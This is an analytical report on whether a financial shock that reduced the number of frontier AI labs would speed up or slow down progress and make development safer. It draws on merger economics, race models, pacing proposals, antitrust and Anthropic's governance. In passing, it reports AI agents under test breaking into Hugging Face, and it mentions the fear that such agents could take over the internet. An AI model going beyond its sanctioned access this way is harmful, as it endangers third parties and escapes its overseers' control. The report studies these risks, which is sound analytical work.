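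The Chinese developers are the hardest to predict. Moonshot and Z.ai probably earn too little revenue to fund frontier training themselves, but DeepSeek's results suggest they may need much less compute than American labs do. If the freeze affected only American and European investors, all four might keep going and make up a larger part of the frontier. US limits on chip exports could then matter more to them than money.

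A demand crash could leave the fewest developers, because Meta and Alibaba might cut back at the same time as OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai were looking for companies to buy them. Google would still be the safest of the nine because it has advertising profits and its own chips.

### How a surviving lab falls behind

Suppose a lab tied for first place froze its compute for two years while a competitor kept expanding its compute on the old trend. By the earlier estimate, the lab would end up about a year behind, or 14 points on Epoch's index. That is more than the roughly 12 points that separated OpenAI in first place from SpaceX in ninth in June 2026. The lab could keep its name, its owners and most of its customers, but it would no longer be a frontier developer under a six-month rule.

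If every developer slowed down together, the number counted as frontier developers would depend on whether the cutoff was measured in months or points. In June 2026 Meta was 6.7 points behind OpenAI, which is just under six months at the usual pace. If the whole frontier moved at half speed, the same gap would equal more than eleven months. A six-month cutoff would then exclude Meta even though its gap in points had not grown, while a ten-point cutoff would still include it. The count could also rise during a freeze if the leaders stalled and developers with cheaper methods caught up.

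## Would fewer developers speed up or slow down progress?

After a shock, each surviving frontier developer might have more chips, which would speed up its research, but also fewer rivals, which would probably give it less reason to hurry.

### What pooled compute is worth

Suppose two equal labs merge, and each has been increasing its training compute fivefold a year. The merged lab can train a model with twice as much compute as either could have used alone. Without the merger, each lab would have reached that amount by itself in about five months:

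log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months

If the merged lab keeps increasing its compute fivefold a year, it stays five months ahead of where the separate labs would have been, but its lead doesn't grow.

Some of the gain would also arrive late. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, as in the earlier freeze example, doubling training compute advances progress by only about three months at first. The other two months come later, as researchers use the extra chips for experiments, if compute is what limits their work.

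Most real mergers would pool less. Epoch AI's estimates of developers' compute at the end of 2025 imply the following head starts:

| Merger | Combined compute, compared with the larger lab's | Head start |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal labs | 2× | 5.2 months |
| Google and Anthropic | 1.75× | 4.2 months |
| OpenAI and Meta | 1.57× | 3.4 months |
| OpenAI and SpaceX | 1.36× | 2.3 months |

Merging also ends duplicated work, such as two labs running the same failed experiment without telling each other. The table already includes that saving, because it assumes that every research chip serves a single programme. It may overstate the saving, since labs learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. If a lab already benefits from a third of its rival's experiments, a merger between equals increases its useful experiments by half rather than doubling them.

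### What a merger can destroy

If clashes between research groups waste a quarter of the merged lab's compute, the head start for two equal labs falls from five months to three. If they waste half, it falls to zero. The lab may also have to choose between two model families, move customers from one to the other, and rewrite software for different chips. If that work delays its next model by five months, that model arrives no sooner than it would have without the merger.

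Google tried something similar inside one company when it combined its Google Brain and DeepMind research groups in April 2023. It released its first Gemini model that December. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) ranked Google second among AI labs in November 2024, although the rise of large language models had caught both of its research groups by surprise. The merger may have helped, but Google was also under heavy pressure from ChatGPT.

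A merger does more lasting damage if it reduces the growth rate. The next table assumes that two equal labs merge without wasting anything, but then increase their compute more slowly than they would have done as rivals:

| Cut in the growth rate | New growth of compute, per year | Time until the head start is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.3× | 4.3 years |
| 25% | 3.3× | 1.7 years |
| 50% | 2.2× | 10 months |

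Even if consolidation made the remaining developers only slightly less ambitious, the resulting slowdown would eventually outweigh the gain from pooling their chips. The effect of competition on developers therefore matters more here than the size of that gain.

### Fewer independent ideas

Suppose each lab has a 30% chance of finding an important new method in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one lab finds it is 83% with five labs, 66% with three, and 30% with one.

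Those odds stay the same after a merger if the merged lab keeps backing as many independent ideas as its parts did. But a single management team may use most of its AI chips on one favourite approach. Google Brain researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI was the first to bet on large language models, according to Korinek and Vipra. If Google had owned OpenAI, it might have used OpenAI's chips for something else.

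Ideas also spread quickly. Other developers soon adopted reasoning models after OpenAI introduced them, so an extra lab can speed up the whole field even if it never takes the lead.

### Arrow and Schumpeter

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer, because a new product partly replaces the monopolist's own sales. If a new AI model would earn $10 billion, a newcomer would gain the full amount, but a company already earning $6 billion from an older model would gain only $4 billion.

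Igami (2013), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied data on hard-disk makers from 1981 to 1998. Established makers introduced new products later than newcomers, even though they had lower costs and good reason to introduce them first. Fear of taking sales from their existing products explained at least 51% of the delay.

In 1942, Joseph Schumpeter emphasised the reward for innovation. If rivals copy a new product within weeks and start a price war, nobody earns back the cost of developing it. Some monopoly profit may therefore be necessary to get companies to do research.

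High fixed costs make Schumpeter's argument more relevant to AI. Korinek and Vipra write that training a model is expensive, while serving one more customer is fairly cheap. Suppose AI customers pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a frontier training run costs $5 billion. Five equal labs would have $4 billion each, too little to pay for a run out of a year's income, while two would have $10 billion each. *Power Couple?* (2026), a paper on AI and renewable energy, reaches a similar result. In its formal model, sharing the market lowers each developer's return from a more capable AI model, and a market with too little revenue supports only one developer.

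Outside investors covered such gaps during the boom, but in a funding freeze Schumpeter's problem would become much more serious.

### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence for both arguments. They studied 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents per company, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often, and competition by profit margins, with thinner margins indicating fiercer competition.

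Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. It peaked at close to the level of competition in the typical industry, which had an average margin of about 5% after financing costs. Innovation could also have affected competition, so they looked at policy changes that altered competition but had little to do with innovation. They found the same pattern using changes such as Margaret Thatcher's privatisations and the European single market.

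Their explanation depends on how close the rivals are. Take an industry with two companies, in which a company with better technology than its rival earns $10 billion:

| Profit, $ billion | Rivals avoid a price war | Rivals fight a price war |
|---|---|---|
| Company ahead of its rival | 10 | 10 |
| Each company when they are level | 5 | 0 |
| Company behind its rival | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain from pulling ahead** | **5** | **10** |
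| **Immediate gain from catching up** | **5** | **0** |

Fierce competition makes closely matched companies try harder to get ahead, but it discourages a company that has fallen behind. In the British data, industries with closely matched companies produced more patents at every level of competition, and the upside-down U relating patents to competition was steeper in those industries.

OpenAI and Anthropic were almost exactly level in June 2026, so rivalry between them probably sped up progress. It may have had less effect on developers that were most of a year behind.

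The peak of the curve doesn't correspond to a particular number of AI labs, because two companies in a price war can compete harder than six that avoid one. Profit margins are also a misleading measure of competition in AI. A lab that loses money because it is spending heavily on its next model would seem to face extreme competition, even if it made a large profit on each customer.

In a 2002 version of the paper, Aghion and colleagues also predicted that debt can push companies to innovate more, especially where competition is weak, and the British data fitted that prediction. Debt may stop managers from becoming complacent, but a lab still needs money for chips, and the French companies that struggled to borrow cut their research in recessions.

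### Buying a rival to shut it down

An incumbent might buy a weakened lab to get rid of a competitor. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma's *Killer Acquisitions* (2021) looked for such purchases in the drug industry, where projects can be tracked after they change owners. It covered more than 16,000 projects from over 4,000 companies.

One example is Questcor, which had the only American drug of its type for a group of rare diseases, including a form of infantile epilepsy. In 2013 it bought the American rights to develop a competing drug, Synacthen, and then didn't develop it.

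Cunningham and colleagues found that acquired drug projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in a given year if the buyer already had a similar drug than if it didn't. The difference was concentrated where few other drugs competed and where the buyer's patent had years left to run. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in their data were meant to shut down a project.

Buyers don't seem to have bought the companies just to get their scientists, since only 22% of the inventors at the acquired companies ended up working for the buyer, and those who did didn't become more productive there. Cunningham and colleagues also found no sign that the projects were already failing before the purchase.

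The drug results apply only partly to AI. A patent can stop anyone else from developing a drug, but researchers who leave a closed lab can build a similar model elsewhere. Incumbents have also usually wanted the team, as Microsoft did at Inflection. And closing one lab does little to protect a buyer that still faces four others. A buyer would have a much stronger motive to close a lab if only two or three developers were left.

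An incumbent that buys a rival could still slow progress, even if it doesn't intend to shut down the rival's work. If Google bought Anthropic, it would have little reason to keep training both Gemini and Claude at full scale.

### How few hard-disk makers were enough?

The number of hard-disk makers fell from about a dozen to three in 20 years, mostly through mergers. Igami and Uetake (2020) used that history in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* to estimate how many makers the industry needed.

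Igami and Uetake built a model in which each company repeatedly chooses whether to upgrade its technology, buy a rival, leave the industry or carry on as before. They estimated the costs of those choices from what companies actually did. In a 2016 draft, they report that the incentive to innovate rose steeply as the number of companies went from one to three. Beyond three, the effect varied by company and period, with the incentive still rising slowly for the most productive companies but often falling for the weakest.

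Igami and Uetake then simulated what would have happened under different merger rules. The results come from their 2019 presentation:

| Fewest makers that mergers could leave | Total innovations | Average level of the best technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| 3 (the usual American rule) | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| 4 | 49.4 | 13.74 |
| 5 | 49.9 | 13.74 |
| 6 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

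Relaxing the limit from six makers to three reduced innovations by about 3%, and relaxing it from three to one reduced them by another 7%. The differences look small partly because the simulation starts with about a dozen makers, so the limit affects only the later years. Igami and Uetake concluded that the American rule was about right, though their 2016 draft had favoured a limit of five.

Like AI mergers, hard-disk mergers mainly gave the buyer a team of engineers and their knowledge, because equipment became obsolete within a few quarters.

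But the model leaves out the discovery of new methods, which is the most important part of progress in AI. The amount of data that fits on a disk was doubling roughly every year, and Igami and Uetake assumed that this would continue whatever the companies did. An "innovation" in the table is one company upgrading its factories to make better use of that trend. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about whether three rivals keep investing, but much less about whether they would discover new methods as fast as six.

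### The memory-chip shake-out

The makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers, went through something closer to a financial shock. They built too many factories before 2008, and then demand and credit collapsed together. Qimonda, a German maker, filed for insolvency in January 2009, found no buyer for its business and closed its main factory. Elpida of Japan survived with government help until February 2012, when it filed for bankruptcy. Micron, an American rival, bought it in July 2013 for about ¥200 billion ($2 billion) and kept its main factory running.

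Several Taiwanese makers also stopped or cut back production of standard memory chips. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were left with more than 90% of the market.

The survivors added little capacity in 2012 and 2013, and the price of standard memory roughly doubled between late 2012 and late 2013, partly because of a fire at an SK Hynix factory in September 2013. With better profits, the three companies went on to develop new generations of memory, including the stacked memory that AI chips use.

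Three companies were therefore enough to keep the technology improving, but they built factories more cautiously than the larger group had. In AI, such caution could slow the technology itself, because developers need more computing capacity to make better models. Three surviving labs might all want to invent the next method and still order fewer chips than five labs competing for customers.

### Rivalry among AI labs

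Korinek and Vipra expected economies of scale to favour concentration, but they saw fierce competition. By November 2024, 16 labs had models that beat the original GPT-4. OpenAI updated its model seven times in less than 20 months and cut the cost of producing text by 92%. It repeatedly released an update shortly after a rival took first place.

xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as evidence that anyone willing to spend enough can challenge the leaders. In a boom, even a small group of developers has to worry about newcomers. After a financial shock, few newcomers could raise the money, so three developers would face less pressure than three developers in 2024 did.

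Frequent releases don't prove that research is faster. Within days of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it, and Google released new models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (2026) mentions speculation that American labs hold finished models in reserve for such moments, but notes that no public evidence confirms this. Nobody trains a frontier model in a few days, so Kimi K3 affected at most the timing of Anthropic's release. Rivalry can even make training runs smaller, as it apparently did with GPT-5.

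*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of labs could affect research. It covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab in the model wants to reach the end of this period early to win customers, but also fears a catastrophe that would ruin every lab.

| Competing labs | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period |
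|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months |

Gan gives each lab the same amount of compute regardless of how many labs there are, so fewer labs means less compute in total. As a rough correction, suppose that going from three labs to two doubled the compute of both survivors, which is more than one merger could do. If they still used 11% of it for research, the period would last about 23 months, five months longer than with three labs, so in this model the loss of competition slows progress more than the pooled compute speeds it up.

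The exact numbers deserve little weight because Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend half their compute on research, and left out the income from serving customers. If every additional lab also adds its own danger, competition for customers puts the most pressure on labs when there are three of them, and less when there are four or five.

Other models also link competition to speed. Gan cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026), in which dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed. But Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that even two rivals can keep racing indefinitely if they think the risk is low.

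### If three to five strong rivals remain

The hard-disk evidence suggests that going from five strong developers to three would weaken the incentive to invest only slightly, while going from three to two or one would weaken it more. The memory-chip case is consistent with this, subject to the warning about capacity. We can't learn much from either industry about how many labs it takes to find new ideas, so three labs could still be noticeably worse than five.

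Competition would keep progress fast only if the remaining developers were close rivals. If Google pulled a year ahead because two others had stopped adding compute, there would still be three developers, but Google would have less reason to hurry, and the other two might give up on catching it.

Which developers survive also matters. A better AI assistant could partly replace Google's search business, whereas OpenAI has no older business to protect. Arrow's argument implies that a group of three incumbents would be less eager to release such products than a group that included an independent lab, although fear of losing customers to each other would still push them to do so.

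Consolidation could recover only part of the time lost to a shock. If five equal labs became three and divided the five labs' compute equally, each would gain about four months, less than the year or more lost to a two-year spending freeze. If the three labs then increased their compute 10% more slowly than five would have, they would lose those four months in a little over three years.

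## Would fewer developers make AI development safer?

Competition can push a lab to cut safety checks as well as to work faster. Testing a new model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a competitor that tests less may release first and win customers. If that pressure is the main danger, a shock that removed some developers could make AI safer even if the remaining developers improved their models as quickly as before.

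### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this argument into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

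score = capability − safety

The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity", or how much it dislikes losing. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a safe rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at:

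*s* = µ ÷ (*e* × *n*)

With more teams, each one wins less often, so the cost of carelessness falls while the benefit stays the same.

If everyone knows every team's capability, the strongest team always wins, and it is only as careful as its lead allows. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. Adding teams tends to put a close rival behind the leader. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is:

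| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Everybody knows every capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |

These percentages aren't forecasts, because they depend on arbitrary values for µ and *e*. But in both columns the risk is lower with fewer teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Reducing enmity between teams would help about as much. Halving it among five teams lowers the risk in the last column from 83% to 67%, and so does removing three of the teams.

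### When fewer teams don't help

The result can reverse if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the biggest risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When µ is at least *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1, the formula is:

risk = (*k* ÷ µ)^*n* ÷ (*n* + 1)

With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 0.5% with five teams and 2.1% with two. At that level of enmity, though, five teams are safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5%. Frontier labs also know a good deal about each other from released products and benchmark scores, although they may not know about rivals' unreleased work.

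How close the leaders are can matter more than how many teams there are. When capabilities are public and µ and *e* are both 1, the risk is simply 1 minus the leader's margin:

| Race | Leader's margin over second place | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Five teams with a strong leader | 0.50 | 50% |
| Two teams, average margin | 0.33 | 67% |
| Five teams, average margin | 0.17 | 83% |
| Two closely matched teams | 0.05 | 95% |

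In this version of the model, teams in third place and below have no effect on safety. On Epoch AI's capability index in June 2026, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points and Google by about six. If all seven developers behind OpenAI and Anthropic had shut down, the model would imply no gain in safety. If OpenAI had dropped out, Anthropic would have led Google by about six points and could have been more cautious. But if Google had bought OpenAI and kept its technology, the race at the top would have been as close as before.

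### Later models

*To regulate or not* (2019) describes a longer race in which each team chooses in every round whether to follow safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down. A team that is careful half the time runs half the risk of disaster. In the main version of this model, and in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a disaster ruins the teams that took the risk. That gives each team a selfish reason for caution, but the reason is weaker when much of the damage would fall on other people.

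*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a similar game from two companies to larger groups. In each round, a careful company advances one step and gives up some of its payoff, while a careless one advances 1.5 steps. The race stops after a hidden number of rounds, and the leader wins the prize unless its accumulated risks cause a setback. Even with two companies, a careless company earns a higher payoff in every round, so both would still be tempted to be careless if the other competitors were removed.

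A trailing lab may also be more dangerous than in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where losing teams never build anything. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that trailing players are the ones who take risks. A lab that lost its funding and fell behind could still release a poorly tested model to win back customers. A large gap between first and second place is therefore less reassuring than it appears from the table.

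Gan's model, described earlier, is more favourable to consolidation because two labs race less hard in it than four or five do. Fudenberg and Koh's model is less reassuring because even two rivals may never stop racing in it.

### One accident or many

A developer can cause an accident without winning a race. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

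Suppose each developer has a 10% chance a year of a serious failure, independently of the others, and that all developers have equally many users:

| Developers | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |

If one lab's escaped agents could damage the whole internet, the first column of percentages matters most and having fewer developers is safer. If the failure is a hidden flaw in a product, users can switch to an unaffected competitor, so the main danger is that every product fails at once. A flaw at one of two developers would also reach half of all users, compared with a fifth if there were five.

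If the five developers copy each other's methods, the same flaw can appear in all their models, so they provide less protection than the table implies. Supporters of consolidation can also reply that a merged lab could afford better testing, which would lower the 10%, though the lab would have to choose to spend the money that way.

### Could a few developers agree to slow down?

Developers could in principle avoid the race by agreeing on limits. The usual obstacle is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work) is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that winning may bring smaller benefits than people assume, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race too.

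Agreement should be easier with fewer parties. If each developer independently has an 80% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all keep it is 13% with nine developers and 51% with three. Going from nine developers to three also reduces the number of pairs that may need to check on each other from 36 to three.

Even with only two developers, whether they race depends on more than their number. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute of a leader and a laggard. Both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and doubts about the prize. In the case where the laggard sprints, it stops when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful,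 but restricting its chips does not have that effect.

A frightening incident might therefore encourage cooperation more than a merger would. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development," according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### The 2026 proposals to pace the frontier

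In his September essay, Amodei proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was especially worried about AI building its own successors. The plan has three parts:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get access similar to an employee's, so that they can check a company's training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
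2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express, which is some evidence that a small group can agree quickly, at least on a general aim. On 29 September the leading labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. When officials met the six signatories in early December, the commitments included hiring an external auditor by the end of the year and having a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither commitment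 limits how fast a company may improve its models.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint from Axios, lists mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Eleven weeks after the first essay, there were still no new laws.

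Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, already dominate the frontier. If he is right, a financial shock could hardly reduce the number of leading developers further. The leaders of both companies publicly agreed on the need to slow down, but they produced no binding limit. They lacked legal permission, the consent of governments and a way to verify compliance.

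Governments may be the hardest to persuade to support a slowdown. President Donald Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Xi Jinping called it a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto. Consolidation among American labs would leave that rivalry in place. It also wouldn't reach everyone trying to build very capable AI. A 2020 survey cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries.

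### Would Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't make its models safe enough, but it removed that promise in February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In June the company said it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

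Anthropic gave investors a similar message in its prospectus. As thezvi reads it, Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the pacing plan to apply across the industry. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors.

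Anthropic then delayed its next model unilaterally. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved the main training run from November to January and continued smaller research projects. At the usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.6 points. That is more than five times the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in June, so the delay was not trivial, although the continuing research would recover some of the lost progress.

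The six-week delay shows that a developer with a close rival can hold back without a formal agreement, but not that it would accept a year's delay. Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing. A lab with 18 months of cash left would find even six weeks harder to afford, so a financial shock could leave fewer developers to reach an agreement but make each one less willing to sign.

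Developers outside the agreement limit how long a pause can last. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on average, according to TechCentral.ie. A 90-day wait would cut that lead to about one month if it delayed the closed labs' progress by the full 90 days.

### Why competition law gets in the way

Competitors can coordinate more easily when there are fewer of them, for good or bad purposes, which is why competition authorities worry about both mergers and agreements. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that when competitors agree to restrict output, US courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the reasons for it. A joint pause could count as such an agreement.

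Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but developers may not trust one another to comply. Binding promises, inspections and penalties would make the pause more reliable, but they would also help prove that the developers had made an illegal agreement.

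The risk has already appeared in practice. Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reported a lawsuit claiming that a slowdown could harm paying subscribers.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they can slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson was hostile to the idea. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that other current and former officials think companies can cooperate on safety under existing law. Official 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks offers a model for exchanging technical warnings, but it doesn't settle whether labs may agree on the pace of development.

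A merger would avoid this legal problem, because a single company can set its own pace, but the merged lab could also speed up again whenever it liked. Felstead considers the cleanest solution to be a law requiring every developer to stop at certain thresholds. Such a law would bind nine companies as effectively as three, so the case for consolidation as a way to coordinate is strongest if governments refuse to act.

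Mandatory rules could reduce the number of developers. Trump's adviser David Sacks objects that large labs can afford the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but makers of small custom models can't. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the plan would protect incumbents from newcomers. But small models can also be dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. The rules could still exempt models below a certain capability, which would answer much of Sacks's objection.

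### Power, outside checks and regulation

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the safest race has a leader so far ahead that nobody can threaten its lead. The model does not cover what the leader does after winning. Anthropic's prospectus describes AI as having "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. A company that alone controlled such a technology could make its models favour its own interests, and outsiders would have no comparable AI to help them detect it.

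Having several strong developers provides some protection. Customers and governments can switch suppliers, and rivals have a reason to expose one another's failures. Researchers who object to their employer's plans can also work elsewhere. A company's internal rules are a weaker substitute, since its leaders can greatly influence them. At Anthropic, a company run by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, although a separate trust can choose most of the directors, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

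Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial races are dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its CEO, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Evaluators could provide an outside check, but The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator with nine such clients can afford to lose one by publishing bad news, but an evaluator with two would lose half its business. Public funding would reduce the pressure to withhold bad news.

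People who favour fewer developers can reply that a government would find it easier to supervise three companies than nine. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But a bank can also become too important to treat strictly, as when Britain set aside competition concerns to rescue HBOS. If a government relied on two labs for its cyber defences, it might hesitate to shut down either lab's best model, even if that lab behaved very badly.

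### Separating number, survivors and pace

A shock could change how many developers there are, which ones survive and how fast they progress. To isolate the effect of having fewer developers, suppose five equally careful labs became three, with the same gaps between them and the same pace of progress. Accidents could start in fewer places and any agreement would have fewer parties, but the remaining three labs would have more power. Development would plausibly be safer, though probably only modestly, and the gain could disappear if only one lab remained.

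Suppose one of nine developers fails. Safety would improve if it were the least careful one and get worse if it were the most careful. A financial shock favors developers with cash, income and rich backers, none of which guarantees caution. It could also remove a developer that is far ahead and leave two equal rivals.

A slower pace could help even if every developer survived. Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. By the earlier estimates, a two-year freeze in spending would delay progress by 12 to 20 months, which is in the same range. But the delay might come too late for the danger he described. In September 2026 he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over the internet, and a freeze that began in January 2027 would have little effect on total compute until 2028.

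Labs also have less control over what they cut in a financial slowdown than in a planned one. During its planned delay, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. It kept its chips and could choose which training run to postpone. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that the company wants pacing to apply to future models that could fully automate AI research, and that it kept releasing less capable ones. A credit freeze would affect models regardless of their capability, and a lab running out of money might cut safety research along with everything else.

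## What would happen to safety-focused labs and safety teams?

Safety research brings in little money in the short run, so a lab running out of cash has a reason to cut it. A new owner might also cut it for other reasons. Anthropic has unusually elaborate legal protections against both risks, which its prospectus describes in detail.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders in an ordinary corporation elect the directors and often pay them in shares. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. This duty lets them give up profit for safety but doesn't specify how much.

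Anthropic also separates votes from financial stakes:

| Who holds the shares | What they can vote on | Financial stake in these shares |
|---|---|---|
| Public investors (Class A) | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them | Yes |
| Mainly strategic partners (Class N) | Almost nothing | Yes |
| The seven co-founders (Class F) | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote | No |
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | The election and removal of most directors | No |
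| Other employees (Class E) | A few special matters | No |

The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who can appoint and remove four of its seven directors, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves. They would have to choose directors willing to do so.

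Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve the assessment if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI already creates much of the same risk. That rule could matter in a crisis, because a lab losing customers to less careful rivals would be very tempted to use this argument.

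Investors had more power over the trust under its original design, which let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described this as a failsafe for stockholders, while *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* saw it as a reason to doubt that the trust could resist them. Under the new structure, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi. The employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

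### If the share price falls

A fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't transfer control to anyone. Suppose the price fell by 90%, from $83 to $8.30, and Anthropic raised $50 billion by selling new shares. The buyers would own about a quarter of the company, but the founders would still have 50.1% of the general vote. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) confirms that new Class A shares don't dilute the founders' majority.

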